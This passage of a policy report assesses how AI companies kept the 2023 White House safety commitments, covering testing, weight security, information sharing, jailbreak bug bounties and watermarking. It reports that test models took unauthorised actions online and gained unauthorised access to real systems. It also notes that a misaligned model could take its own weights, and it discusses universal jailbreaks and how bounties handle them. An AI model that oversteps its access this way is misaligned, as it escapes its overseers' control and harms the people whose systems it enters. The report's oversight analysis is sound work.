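The experts still found large gaps. The Future of Life Institute reports that no company ran human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people with and without access to a model do a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it. A model can do well in a written biology exam without being much help to a novice in a laboratory, so the exam can't replace these trials. However, the institute's own evidence on Google includes early results from an outside laboratory's uplift trial, apparently from the report on Gemini 3 Pro.

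Almost no company had arranged an independent review of its safety tests. A reviewer checks whether the tests were sound and whether the company's conclusions follow from the results, which is different from trying to attack the model. Without a review, readers have to trust that the company chose suitable tests and tried hard enough to bring out what the model could do. The experts also worried that outside testers may not be independent when developers pay them, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI do.

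OpenAI disclosed that a model was in broad use inside the company before outside testers had finished testing it. Commitment 1 concerns public releases, so this probably doesn't breach it. But a model that could attack computer systems might also do harm during internal use.

The institute says it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so its grades are expert opinions on the testing that companies describe. On that evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are keeping the central promise of commitment 1, to test new models internally and with outside help. However, outsiders cannot confirm that the tests are as thorough as the reports suggest. The index contains no evidence on the other twelve signatories, which include most of the companies with low red-teaming scores in 2024.

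### A falling transparency score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the most recent edition, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18.

The average fell partly because the index changed. The researchers updated the original indicators for the first time, adding questions about how companies acquire data, how people use the models, and how companies monitor that use. A company could therefore disclose as much as it had a year earlier and still score lower. The researchers also scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Of these two changes, only the new questions could explain some of Meta's own drop.

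The index covers thirteen companies, six of which signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), five of the six submitted reports on their own models, and the index team prepared the one on Anthropic. The models scored are older than those in the July 2026 safety index. For example, Meta's score is for Llama 4, so it can't reflect the fuller report on Muse Spark.

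A low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke commitment 6. Companies were most secretive about the data and computing power they used for training, and the commitment does not ask them to disclose either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, which is mainly about how OpenAI collects data, also goes beyond the commitments. Miller reports that the group accused OpenAI of no longer publishing details of its training data and of failing to put effective testing in place. Only the accusation about testing bears directly on what OpenAI promised the White House. OpenAI did not promise in 2023 to publish details of its training data, although the public may well deserve them.

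The Stanford researchers attribute the pattern to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. That fits the uneven record on commitment 6. Meta and OpenAI made the same promise, but it allows a company to publish a long report for one model and a thin one for the next.

### When test results change a release

A company's response to a worrying test result is useful evidence for outsiders who can't inspect the tests. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 some developers had judged their own models' abilities too serious for release without strong restrictions. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards in June 2026.

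This differs greatly from what the complaint about GPT-4o described. Restricting a model can cost a company sales, so it is stronger evidence that the company takes testing seriously than a statement saying so. Meta likewise relied on safeguards to bring Muse Spark within its own limit for release, though Commitment 1 required neither restrictions nor such safeguards.

Both decisions still depended on a company's judgment of its own model, and companies have weakened other promises to act on bad results. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Those pledges were separate from the White House commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted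 the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

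## Model weight security, information sharing and the meaning of silence

Commitments 2 and 3 mostly concern things that companies do out of public view, such as vetting the engineers who handle model weights or warning a rival about a new way to get around safeguards. Verdicts on these two pledges therefore depend heavily on how an assessor judges a company that has published nothing.

The assessments of model weight security seem to contradict each other. Heikkilä's review rated it "good" in July 2024, but Wang and colleagues later gave the sixteen signatories an average score of 17%.

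### What the companies showed about their model weights

In commitment 3, companies promised to do three things with unreleased model weights, and Wang and colleagues gave a point for each. Leaving aside Palantir's default points, the signatories earned eight of the 48 points available.

| Promised act | Companies credited |
|---|---|
| Store and use the weights in an appropriately secure environment | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
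| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic |
| Limit access to people whose jobs require it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

All eight points went to companies that had answered Heikkilä. Of the eleven companies that scored zero, her review had covered only Meta. So a large part of the gap between "good" and 17% comes from the ten companies the magazine did not assess. The six it did assess averaged 44%, still well short of "good", but Heikkilä could also use what they told her privately.

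OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 67% each. OpenAI and Microsoft said they had built a secure research environment and controlled access to it, but neither disclosed an insider-threat programme. Anthropic disclosed one but got no point for limiting access. A company that monitors its own staff for theft very probably also restricts who can access the weights, so the zero is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't.

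As elsewhere in the study, a zero means only that the researchers found too little published evidence. A company could get one for having no security or for having excellent security but publishing nothing about it. The researchers explain this clearly in their methods, but their abstract describes the result as "systemically poor performance" on model weight security. They also call it particularly concerning, partly because governments have made weight security a theme of later policies such as the G7's code of conduct. The scores show that most companies documented their security poorly, but not how well those companies protected their weights.

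### Does silence count as failure?

The case for counting silence as failure draws largely on the researchers' reasons for scoring companies on what they publish. It runs roughly like this:

1. The companies made their promises in public, and earning the public's trust was one of the stated aims.
2. The public has no good reason to trust that a company kept a promise unless the company offers some evidence.
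3. Companies can offer some evidence without harming themselves, since at least one company did so for each of the three acts.
4. A company that publishes nothing has therefore failed at something it could and should have done.

The third premise is probably true, since there is no sign that Microsoft's statement about its secure research environment has helped anyone break in. But the conclusion is only that a silent company has failed to be open. To conclude that it left its weights unprotected, we would also have to assume that a company with good security would have said so publicly.

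That assumption is what the opposing argument attacks:

1. Only commitment 6 asks for regular public reports, so a company that says nothing about its security has not broken a promise by staying silent.
2. Details of a company's defences may help a thief, so a careful company has a reason to withhold them.
3. Some signatories barely develop models, and may have few weights to protect.
4. Some companies that kept commitment 3 would therefore have published nothing, so their silence can't prove that they broke it.

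This argument is sound, but its second premise justifies only some of companies' silence. A would-be thief learns almost nothing from a company's statement that it has an insider-threat programme, though he would learn a lot from an explanation of which behaviour sets off an alarm. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could undermine security, and ask only for the sort of information that companies can disclose without harming themselves.

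The third premise helps only a few of the eleven companies. It fits Palantir and Scale AI, but Apple and Adobe train their own models. Meta is a special case because the researchers judged it on Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had released. Commitment 3 covers only unreleased weights, so by the end of 2024 it no longer applied to that model. It had applied before the release, and Meta presumably had other models in development that it still covered.

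The strength of silence as evidence also depends on what a company has to gain by speaking. Imagine 100 companies, 80 of which run an insider-threat programme. If only ten of those 80 mention it in public, 70 of the 90 silent companies have one, or 78%, so a company's silence barely changes the initial estimate of 80%. A bug bounty is different because it can't work unless outsiders know about it. If 80 of the 100 companies have a bounty and 72 advertise it, only eight of the 28 silent companies have one, or 29%. A score of zero for silence would then be decent evidence that a company has no bounty, but very weak evidence that it has no insider-threat programme.

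Inflection's zero shows how this can go wrong, since the company described its weight security to the Brennan Center soon after the study's cut-off. It is fair to read most zeros on commitment 3 as "unproven". The public can reasonably withhold credit for an unproven claim, and a government might reasonably ask for more proof, but neither should treat it as a broken promise.

### How secure is "appropriately secure"?

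A company that discloses its security measures may still have poor ones, and the commitment doesn't specify which attackers a company should be able to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, provides a scale for this. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. They then defined five security levels.

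| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Level 3 is the lowest level that covers insiders, whom commitment 3 mentions, so it is a sensible minimum for a company that takes the pledge seriously. Level 5 is so demanding that people are still working out what it involves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt at detailed requirements, is meant to defend against attackers with a government's resources and knowledge of techniques that won't become public for years.

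The best recent evidence on where companies stand comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, says the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, who said security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The companies could keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below level 3. Both accounts retell the same newspaper report, so they don't corroborate each other. The difference between them matters because a company at level 3 can probably stop a dishonest employee, while a company just below it may not be able to.

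These are two of the three companies with the highest scores on commitment 3 in 2024. The 67% shows only that each had documented two of the three acts, so there is no contradiction. Anyone who took the score as a measure of safety would have been badly misled. The ratings also leave out the other fourteen signatories, some of which may be weaker.

A company near level 3 has probably kept the letter of commitment 3, which requires an environment secure enough "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release", not one that makes theft impossible. But how much security is appropriate should also depend on what a thief would get. Stolen weights from a 2023 chatbot would mainly have cost the company money, while weights from a model as skilled at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos could give a hostile government a powerful weapon. Security that was appropriate when the companies signed may no longer be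 enough.

The commitment's comparison with trade secrets doesn't help much here because it sets a business standard. If someone steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals, the company bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to pay for the protection everyone else would want. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Companies at or below level 3 are good evidence for that view, since few private firms can hold off a determined state on their own.

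Commitment 3 also covers only the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. An employee can reveal some of this knowledge in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible to visitors. A company that guarded its weights perfectly could therefore keep the commitment and still lose the knowledge a rival needs to build a similar model.

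Anthropic has published more about its security since the 2025 study. In February 2026 it released a risk report of about a hundred pages, roughly two of them on model weight security, with a section on "notable security controls". It included a similar section in its report on the Claude Opus 4.6 model. The first report also lists an appendix that the company redacted completely. Because Anthropic listed the appendix instead of leaving it out, readers know that something is missing, though not what it contained.

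Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists model weight security among "blocking interventions" against misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The 2023 pledge seems to have been aimed at theft by humans. A company now also has to consider whether a model working inside its own systems could take the weights.

### Sixteen forum members and two government agreements

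The signatories did much better on information sharing, with an average of 53%, but this figure combines four very different results.

| What Wang and colleagues looked for | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belonging to a forum for shared standards | 16 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Sharing information with government | 2 |

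All sixteen companies got the forum point because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Counting membership is a natural reading of the commitment, since NIST set up the consortium and the commitment gives a NIST framework as an example of a shared standard.

Belonging to a government consortium did not earn a company the point for sharing information with government. The researchers required evidence that a company had shared non-public information, and they found none that members did so through the consortium. For the same reason, they didn't assume that members used it to warn each other about risks. The seven companies credited with belonging to a forum where companies share such warnings were Stability AI and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

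OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government because of their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers did not count selling AI systems to the government, testifying to Congress or answering an enforcement investigation. Those exclusions are reasonable because a chief executive's testimony is usually public, and a company under investigation may have no choice about what it hands over.

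Still, the scores are harsher than the text of the pledge. Commitment 2 requires only one specific act, joining a forum, and all sixteen signatories did it. Six of them (Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia and Palantir) nevertheless scored 25% because they earned none of the other three points. Those points rest on the phrases "work toward" and "can facilitate", neither of which obliges a company to have shared anything yet. All sixteen companies probably kept the commitment as written, but there is much less evidence that they fulfilled its purpose, which was surely to get warnings to the people who need them.

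A company's silence is an even worse guide to whether it shares information than to whether it secures its model weights. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may lack the authority to disclose what it has shared with a government or another company. If a rival warns Google in confidence about a new jailbreak, Google can't publish the warning to improve its score. A sharing arrangement that works well may therefore leave little public trace. But companies could usually disclose that an arrangement exists, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and they could publish the number of warnings they sent in a year without revealing any of them.

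An agreement to share information doesn't prove that useful information was shared, either. There is now better evidence for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute tested its Claude Mythos 5 model with the cyber safeguards deliberately switched off and with access to the live internet, a level of access ordinary customers don't get. The institute reported on 4 August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. A government body was therefore able to test a leading model in depth and publish an alarming finding, which is roughly what a supporter of commitment 2 would have hoped for. The commitment refers to "governments" in general, so sharing with the British counts.

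Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three other incidents, after an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, some members of Congress complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about disclosing incidents to government bodies and affected parties. They also asked whether the company, which had reviewed 141,006 test runs, could confirm that there were only three incidents. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth.

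This evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept commitment 2, because "work toward" sets no standard for how quickly or completely a company must report an incident. It does show that a company can share a great deal with one government while elected officials in another are still asking for more. The public knows much less about most of the other signatories. The Trump administration's voluntary review of new models gives some companies another way to share information with the government, but it uses a classified benchmark, so outsiders are unlikely to learn much from it about what companies share.

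### When published evidence flatters

Judging companies by what they publish may underrate secretive ones. It may also overrate companies that publish a lot, because they choose what to publish.

For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the testing non-profit METR, read the internal version of the August 2026 report. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the researchers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently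 ruling out misalignment".

This finding is about monitoring what models do, not about guarding weights, so it doesn't show that Anthropic broke commitment 3. But it matters for any method that gives points for published documents, because an assessor working from the public report would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than people who had read the private one. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing the criticism to become public, since it had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions.

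A second METR review found a subtler difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was therefore not false, but it left out how close to two Anthropic thought the factor was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning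 threshold.

Withheld evidence doesn't always affect an assessment's conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents that they use internally. METR states that, apart from cases it notes in the report, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. Companies also sometimes publish things that make them look bad, including things that no company promised the White House it would disclose. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, in his newsletter thezvi, discusses one such disclosure from Anthropic's August report, a case of unmonitored and unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

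METR's statements about redactions suggest a partial answer to the problem of silence. For the November review, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR kept the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. A similar arrangement could work for commitment 3. An outside assessor would see the security measures, and the public would learn only whether they were good enough.

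In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this is enough. She values outside evaluators, but argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature until companies make structured claims that someone could check. Her objection also applies to METR's reviews, because readers can see METR's conclusions about the withheld examples but not the examples themselves. It is more persuasive for misalignment research, where other scientists need the evidence to improve their methods, than for security, where the full evidence might help someone steal the model weights.

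A signatory could already make a structured claim about its security by stating that it meets RAND's level 3 and having an assessor confirm it, without describing any of its defences. But a company at level 2 would have good reason to keep its rating quiet, because criminal gangs would learn from it that they had a fair chance of getting in.

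## Bug bounties and outside reporting of flaws

Eight of the sixteen signatories scored zero on commitment 4 in the 2025 study. Wang and colleagues found the low scores especially surprising because companies have a strong incentive to advertise a bug bounty.

### Why AI models strain the usual bounty

In ordinary software, a company publishes a list of products that outsiders may test and the rules for testing them. Suppose a researcher finds that changing one number in a web address opens another customer's account. She sends the company the steps, an engineer repeats them, and the company rates the flaw's severity, pays her and corrects the code. By long custom, she keeps the flaw private for a few months while the company fixes it, and then she can publish.

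A harmful answer from a chatbot doesn't fit this routine well. Engineers have no faulty line of code to correct, so they may have to retrain the model or add a filter, which may catch one wording of a request but miss another. OpenAI gave a similar reason for excluding the content of model answers from its first bounty.

A model's output is also partly random, so a prompt that worked for the researcher may fail when an engineer tries it. An unreliable prompt can still do harm. If it works only one time in 20, someone who tries it 60 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same prompt may also work on other companies' models, in which case a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed.

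These are good reasons to design a different kind of bounty, but not to do without one. Commitment 4 gives "unsafe behaviors" as its example of a weakness, and the White House's stated reason for the pledge is that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming". One would therefore expect a bounty to catch dangerous behaviour that red-teamers miss.

The option of adding AI systems to an existing bounty weakens this, because that half of the sentence does not mention unsafe behaviours. A company that chooses this option could pay for reports of a flaw that exposes users' conversations but not for reports of a prompt that gets its chatbot to explain how to make a bomb.

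### What the first seven companies offered

All seven companies in the first group had some kind of programme by the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues awarded the points, one for setting up a bounty, contest or prize and one for adding AI systems to an existing bounty.

| Company | What it offered | Main limit | Points out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Existing programme that accepted reports on generative AI | No separate AI bounty | 1 |
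| Anthropic | Bounty for model safety issues, extended to universal jailbreaks | By invitation only | 2 |
| Google | Existing programme, extended to attacks specific to generative AI | Excluded jailbreaks and misuse | 1 |
| Inflection | Pilot bounty for security researchers | Closed to the public | 1 |
| Meta | Existing privacy and security programme that covered its language models | Excluded jailbreaks and misuse | 1 |
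| Microsoft | New AI bounty, including one for its Copilot assistant | Excluded jailbreaks and misuse | 2 |
| OpenAI | Bounty for security flaws in its systems | Excluded the content of model answers | 2 |

A universal jailbreak is one that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide variety of harmful requests.

Writing in Transformer, Zach Stein-Perlman criticised the exclusions at Google, Microsoft and Meta. His objection that such programmes meet the pledge's literal terms but not its purpose is persuasive, given how easily outsiders can find jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that research by one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. A bounty that pays only for conventional security flaws gives nobody a reason to report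 these jailbreaks.

Anthropic was the clear exception. It paid for what the other programmes excluded, though only if it had invited the researcher to take part.

OpenAI's full marks are harder to justify. Pringle (2023) reported that the company launched its bounty in April 2023, three months before it signed the commitments. Wang and colleagues credit OpenAI with expanding the programme to include "model issues", citing the same 2023 document they cite for the launch. But the programme's rules at the time strictly excluded the content of prompts and answers, and Stein-Perlman was still complaining about the exclusion more than a year later. One point, for covering security flaws in an AI product, would have been easier to defend.

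### The nine later signatories

The first group averaged 71% on this commitment, and the other nine companies averaged 6%. Adobe earned the only point among the nine because it had extended its bug bounty to Firefly and to its system for attaching provenance data to files.

Some of the other eight came fairly close. Apple had added Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle its AI requests, to its bounty, but the researchers did not count this as covering the AI itself. Palantir had a bounty that did not mention AI. Scale AI had offered prizes for questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, but the contest did not reward reports of unsafe behaviour. Salesforce lost its points because the scope of its programme was unclear. The researchers found nothing relevant from IBM, Nvidia or Stability AI.

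Cohere's score of zero is the most debatable. The company ran an invite-only bounty, but Wang and colleagues decided it had published too little for anyone to judge what the programme did. They gave Anthropic and Inflection points for programmes that were also closed to the public. Cohere may have disclosed less than those two, but it had also taken the unusual step of explicitly permitting outsiders to carry out "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks on its service. The researchers counted that permission towards safety research in commitment 7 instead.

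A company needs only one point to keep the commitment. Eight of the 16 signatories had documented that they met this standard: all seven in the first group and one of the other nine.

### Can researchers use these channels?

In February 2024 Adam Jones, writing in a personal capacity, tested how well companies' programmes for reporting flaws worked in practice. He reviewed their procedures and submitted test reports to see whether anyone dealt with them. He gave each of the fifteen companies that had signed the commitments by then a score out of 20. Google and Nvidia got full marks, Microsoft got 18, OpenAI 12 and Stability AI one. The first group of companies to sign averaged about 14, and the second about eight.

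Jones thought the general standard was quite low. A company could have scored 17, enough for the top five, just by listing a contact email and answering messages. He found every company's press contact within minutes. Companies handled reports of ordinary security flaws better than reports about their models, and those that used one process for both did better overall.

Jones's results differ from those of the 2025 study. Jones gave Nvidia a perfect score, while Wang and colleagues gave it zero. Adobe got only six out of 20 from Jones but was the only later signatory to earn a point in the 2025 study. These results don't really conflict, because Jones was also assessing promises that companies had made to the British government, which had asked for clear, public ways to report problems with models. Nvidia had an excellent contact point, but Wang and colleagues found no bounty. Commitment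 4 calls for a reward, so zero is a fair score for Nvidia on that pledge. A researcher with an urgent warning might still have preferred to deal with Nvidia.

Researchers who look for jailbreaks also risk losing their accounts or even being sued, because they usually have to ask a model for things that its usage policy forbids. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a "safe harbor", a promise by companies not to punish people who test their models in good faith. According to Wang and colleagues, Longpre's team found that company policies on bounties and outside research were unclear and uneven, and that fear of legal reprisal discouraged people from reporting flaws.

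The commitment does not mention legal protection, so a company can fulfil it without offering any. But a reward is a weak incentive if researchers could lose access to the model by claiming it. Microsoft attached a safe harbour policy to its Copilot bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that such protection may not clearly cover jailbreaks when a programme puts them out of scope, in which case researchers would lack clear legal protection as well as payment.

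The Federation of American Scientists wanted Congress to create a safe harbour for research on generative AI and to have a federal office run bounties for AI safety. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports and a way to send them to every developer affected.

Unclear policies are also common among companies that did not sign the commitments. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods analysed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and reported that vendors differ significantly in whether and how they acknowledge flaws specific to AI. Their results suggest that vendors' policies may also lag behind academic research and real incidents.

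### OpenAI's newer bounties

OpenAI has changed its programmes the most since 2024. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty to the public. It pays for problems that the company's security bounty would not cover, mainly in agents, which are AI systems that can browse the web or act on a user's behalf. For instance, a researcher can claim a reward for showing that hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak its user's private data, or that an agent takes some other action likely to cause material harm.

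This answers much of the complaint that OpenAI did not pay for problems with its models, but some of the conditions are still strict. To qualify, an attack that hijacks an agent through someone else's text must work at least half the time. If 10,000 agents read a page containing an attack that works 5% of the time, it would hijack about 500 of them but would not qualify. OpenAI can make exceptions for flaws outside its listed categories, but only if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

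OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company pays for some through separate private bounties on biological risk. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered only its ChatGPT agent. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) followed a month later, and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) the next spring. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the series into a permanent programme.

| Opened | Model in scope | Task for a single jailbreak prompt | Top reward |
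|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Get answers to ten biological and chemical safety questions | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Get answers to five biological safety questions | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later frontier models | Defeat OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

The August 2025 and April 2026 rounds promised the full reward only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. Any reward for finding another was at OpenAI's discretion, so the rounds were poorly suited to learning how many exist. The permanent programme ends the short application windows and doubles the reward. It is still limited to biology, and researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

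### What the other companies accept

Barton-Cooper and Gleave give the most complete recent account of the other programmes. Both have a stake, because Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. But their descriptions are specific, and they credit companies for improvements.

As of August 2026, they considered OpenAI and Anthropic the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Anthropic runs a bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with conditions much like OpenAI's. Participants may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Both companies grade submissions against criteria that participants can't see.

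Some secrecy is sensible, because a jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions about weapons is dangerous until the developer blocks it. A permanent ban on discussing a jailbreak that no longer works is much harder to justify. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic has been more open about jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It set up a separate channel for reporting them after the model's abilities reportedly led the US government to suspend access to it within days of launch. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. These terms address most of the criticisms about secrecy and shared flaws. But the channel pays nothing, so on its own it would be a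 poor fit for a promise about bounties, contests and prizes, though researchers may value public credit more than money.

Google DeepMind and Meta still exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from their disclosure programmes, so Stein-Perlman's 2024 objection still applies to both. Google says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or report it as illegal, but neither option let them explain how the jailbreak worked or guaranteed a reply. They also dispute Google's reason, since some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google may be right that a conventional bounty is a bad fit, but its current reporting tools are not an adequate replacement.

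Developers are starting to cooperate on flaws that affect more than one of them. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The center has passed warnings about software flaws between companies since 1988.

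FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to respond, and fear of lawsuits may discourage them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help someone sue the company for negligence. If this fear is part of the problem, larger rewards will not fix it, because they would only bring in more reports that the company does not want on record.

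## Watermarks and labels for AI-made content

Commitment 5, on watermarks and provenance data, has the highest average score in the 2025 scoring study, at 92%, and Heikkilä's 2024 review rated it "good". Yet people who track AI-made images and video often say that technology companies have failed to keep their promise to label such content. After a March 2026 test of five social media platforms, David Evan Harris, the former Meta employee who had testified to the Senate, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

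The study gave points to companies that had built ways to mark AI-made content, while its apparent critics tested how often a platform labelled that content.

### What the 92% measures

Wang and colleagues passed half of the companies by default because they had no image or audio model. The other eight averaged 84%, or 96% without Apple. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI got full marks, although Amazon got its audio point by default. Stability AI lost its audio point. Apple got zero because the researchers found no evidence that it had carried out its announced plan to label AI-made images in their metadata.

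These scores are too high to distinguish a company that marks its content well from one that marks it badly. Two of the four points were for having a watermarking or provenance system, one for audio and one for images or video. Another was for a tool that checks whether content came from the company's models, and the last was for working with other firms on a shared framework. Meta got the point for a checking tool because it mentioned building tools to identify marks at scale, though it didn't open a detector to the public until summer 2026. No indicator measured how often a mark survives on its way to a viewer, or whether the viewer sees a label.

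The commitment requires little more, so it would be unfair to blame the researchers for this. Companies promised to build tools and work on a framework, but they did not promise that users would be able to tell what is AI-made.

The limits on which systems the pledge covers matter less than they did. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all released new generators since they began marking content, so the exemption for older systems has little effect. The July scope clause also exempts few image models, because its benchmark is DALL-E 2, which almost any current generator surpasses.

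The pledge still does not cover text, for good technical reasons. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains that signed provenance data works for text only in certain file types, such as PDFs and Office documents. Paraphrasing can remove a watermark in the choice of words, and detectors do worse on short passages.

### From the generator to the viewer

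For a viewer to learn from a label that a post is AI-made, four things usually have to happen:

1. The generator embeds a watermark in the content, attaches provenance data to the file, or does both.
2. The mark survives editing, compression and upload.
3. The platform looks for the mark and recognises it.
4. The platform shows the viewer a label.

Losses at each step multiply. If every step worked 80% of the time, viewers would see a label on only 41% of AI-made posts.

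Many developers use a standard for provenance data from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The data are called Content Credentials. When someone makes a video with OpenAI's Sora, for example, OpenAI attaches a cryptographically signed record stating that generative AI created the file and that OpenAI issued the record. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the record. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own entries, so the record can become a history of the file.

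The signature protects the record from tampering but can't keep it attached to the file. A screenshot, for example, is a new file with no record. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a checker could deter people from removing the record only by treating its absence as suspicious, so honest photographers would have to attach records to real pictures too. A valid record also doesn't prove that a picture is truthful, because a viewer still has to trust whoever signed the record. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, adds that C2PA's guarantee to detect changes covers only part of a file.

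A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels in a pattern too faint for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for that pattern. Google also uses it for audio and video. By May 2026 the company had marked more than 100 billion items this way, according to *Dream machine* (2026). That month OpenAI announced that it had added SynthID to its tools, and Indicator reported that the audio company ElevenLabs and the Korean firm Kakao were adopting it too.

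Heavy compression, filters or edits can still weaken SynthID's watermark. The EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, saw SynthID's detector fail on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image. Some websites claim to remove the watermark. SynthID also can't identify AI-made content from developers that don't use it.

The commitment lets a company use either method alone, but the two work best together. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark holds little information but can survive long enough to reconnect a file to a fuller record stored elsewhere. Young and colleagues consider this combination a promising way to get reliable results. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. For instance, someone could make a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph of a crime so that platforms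 label it as AI-made.

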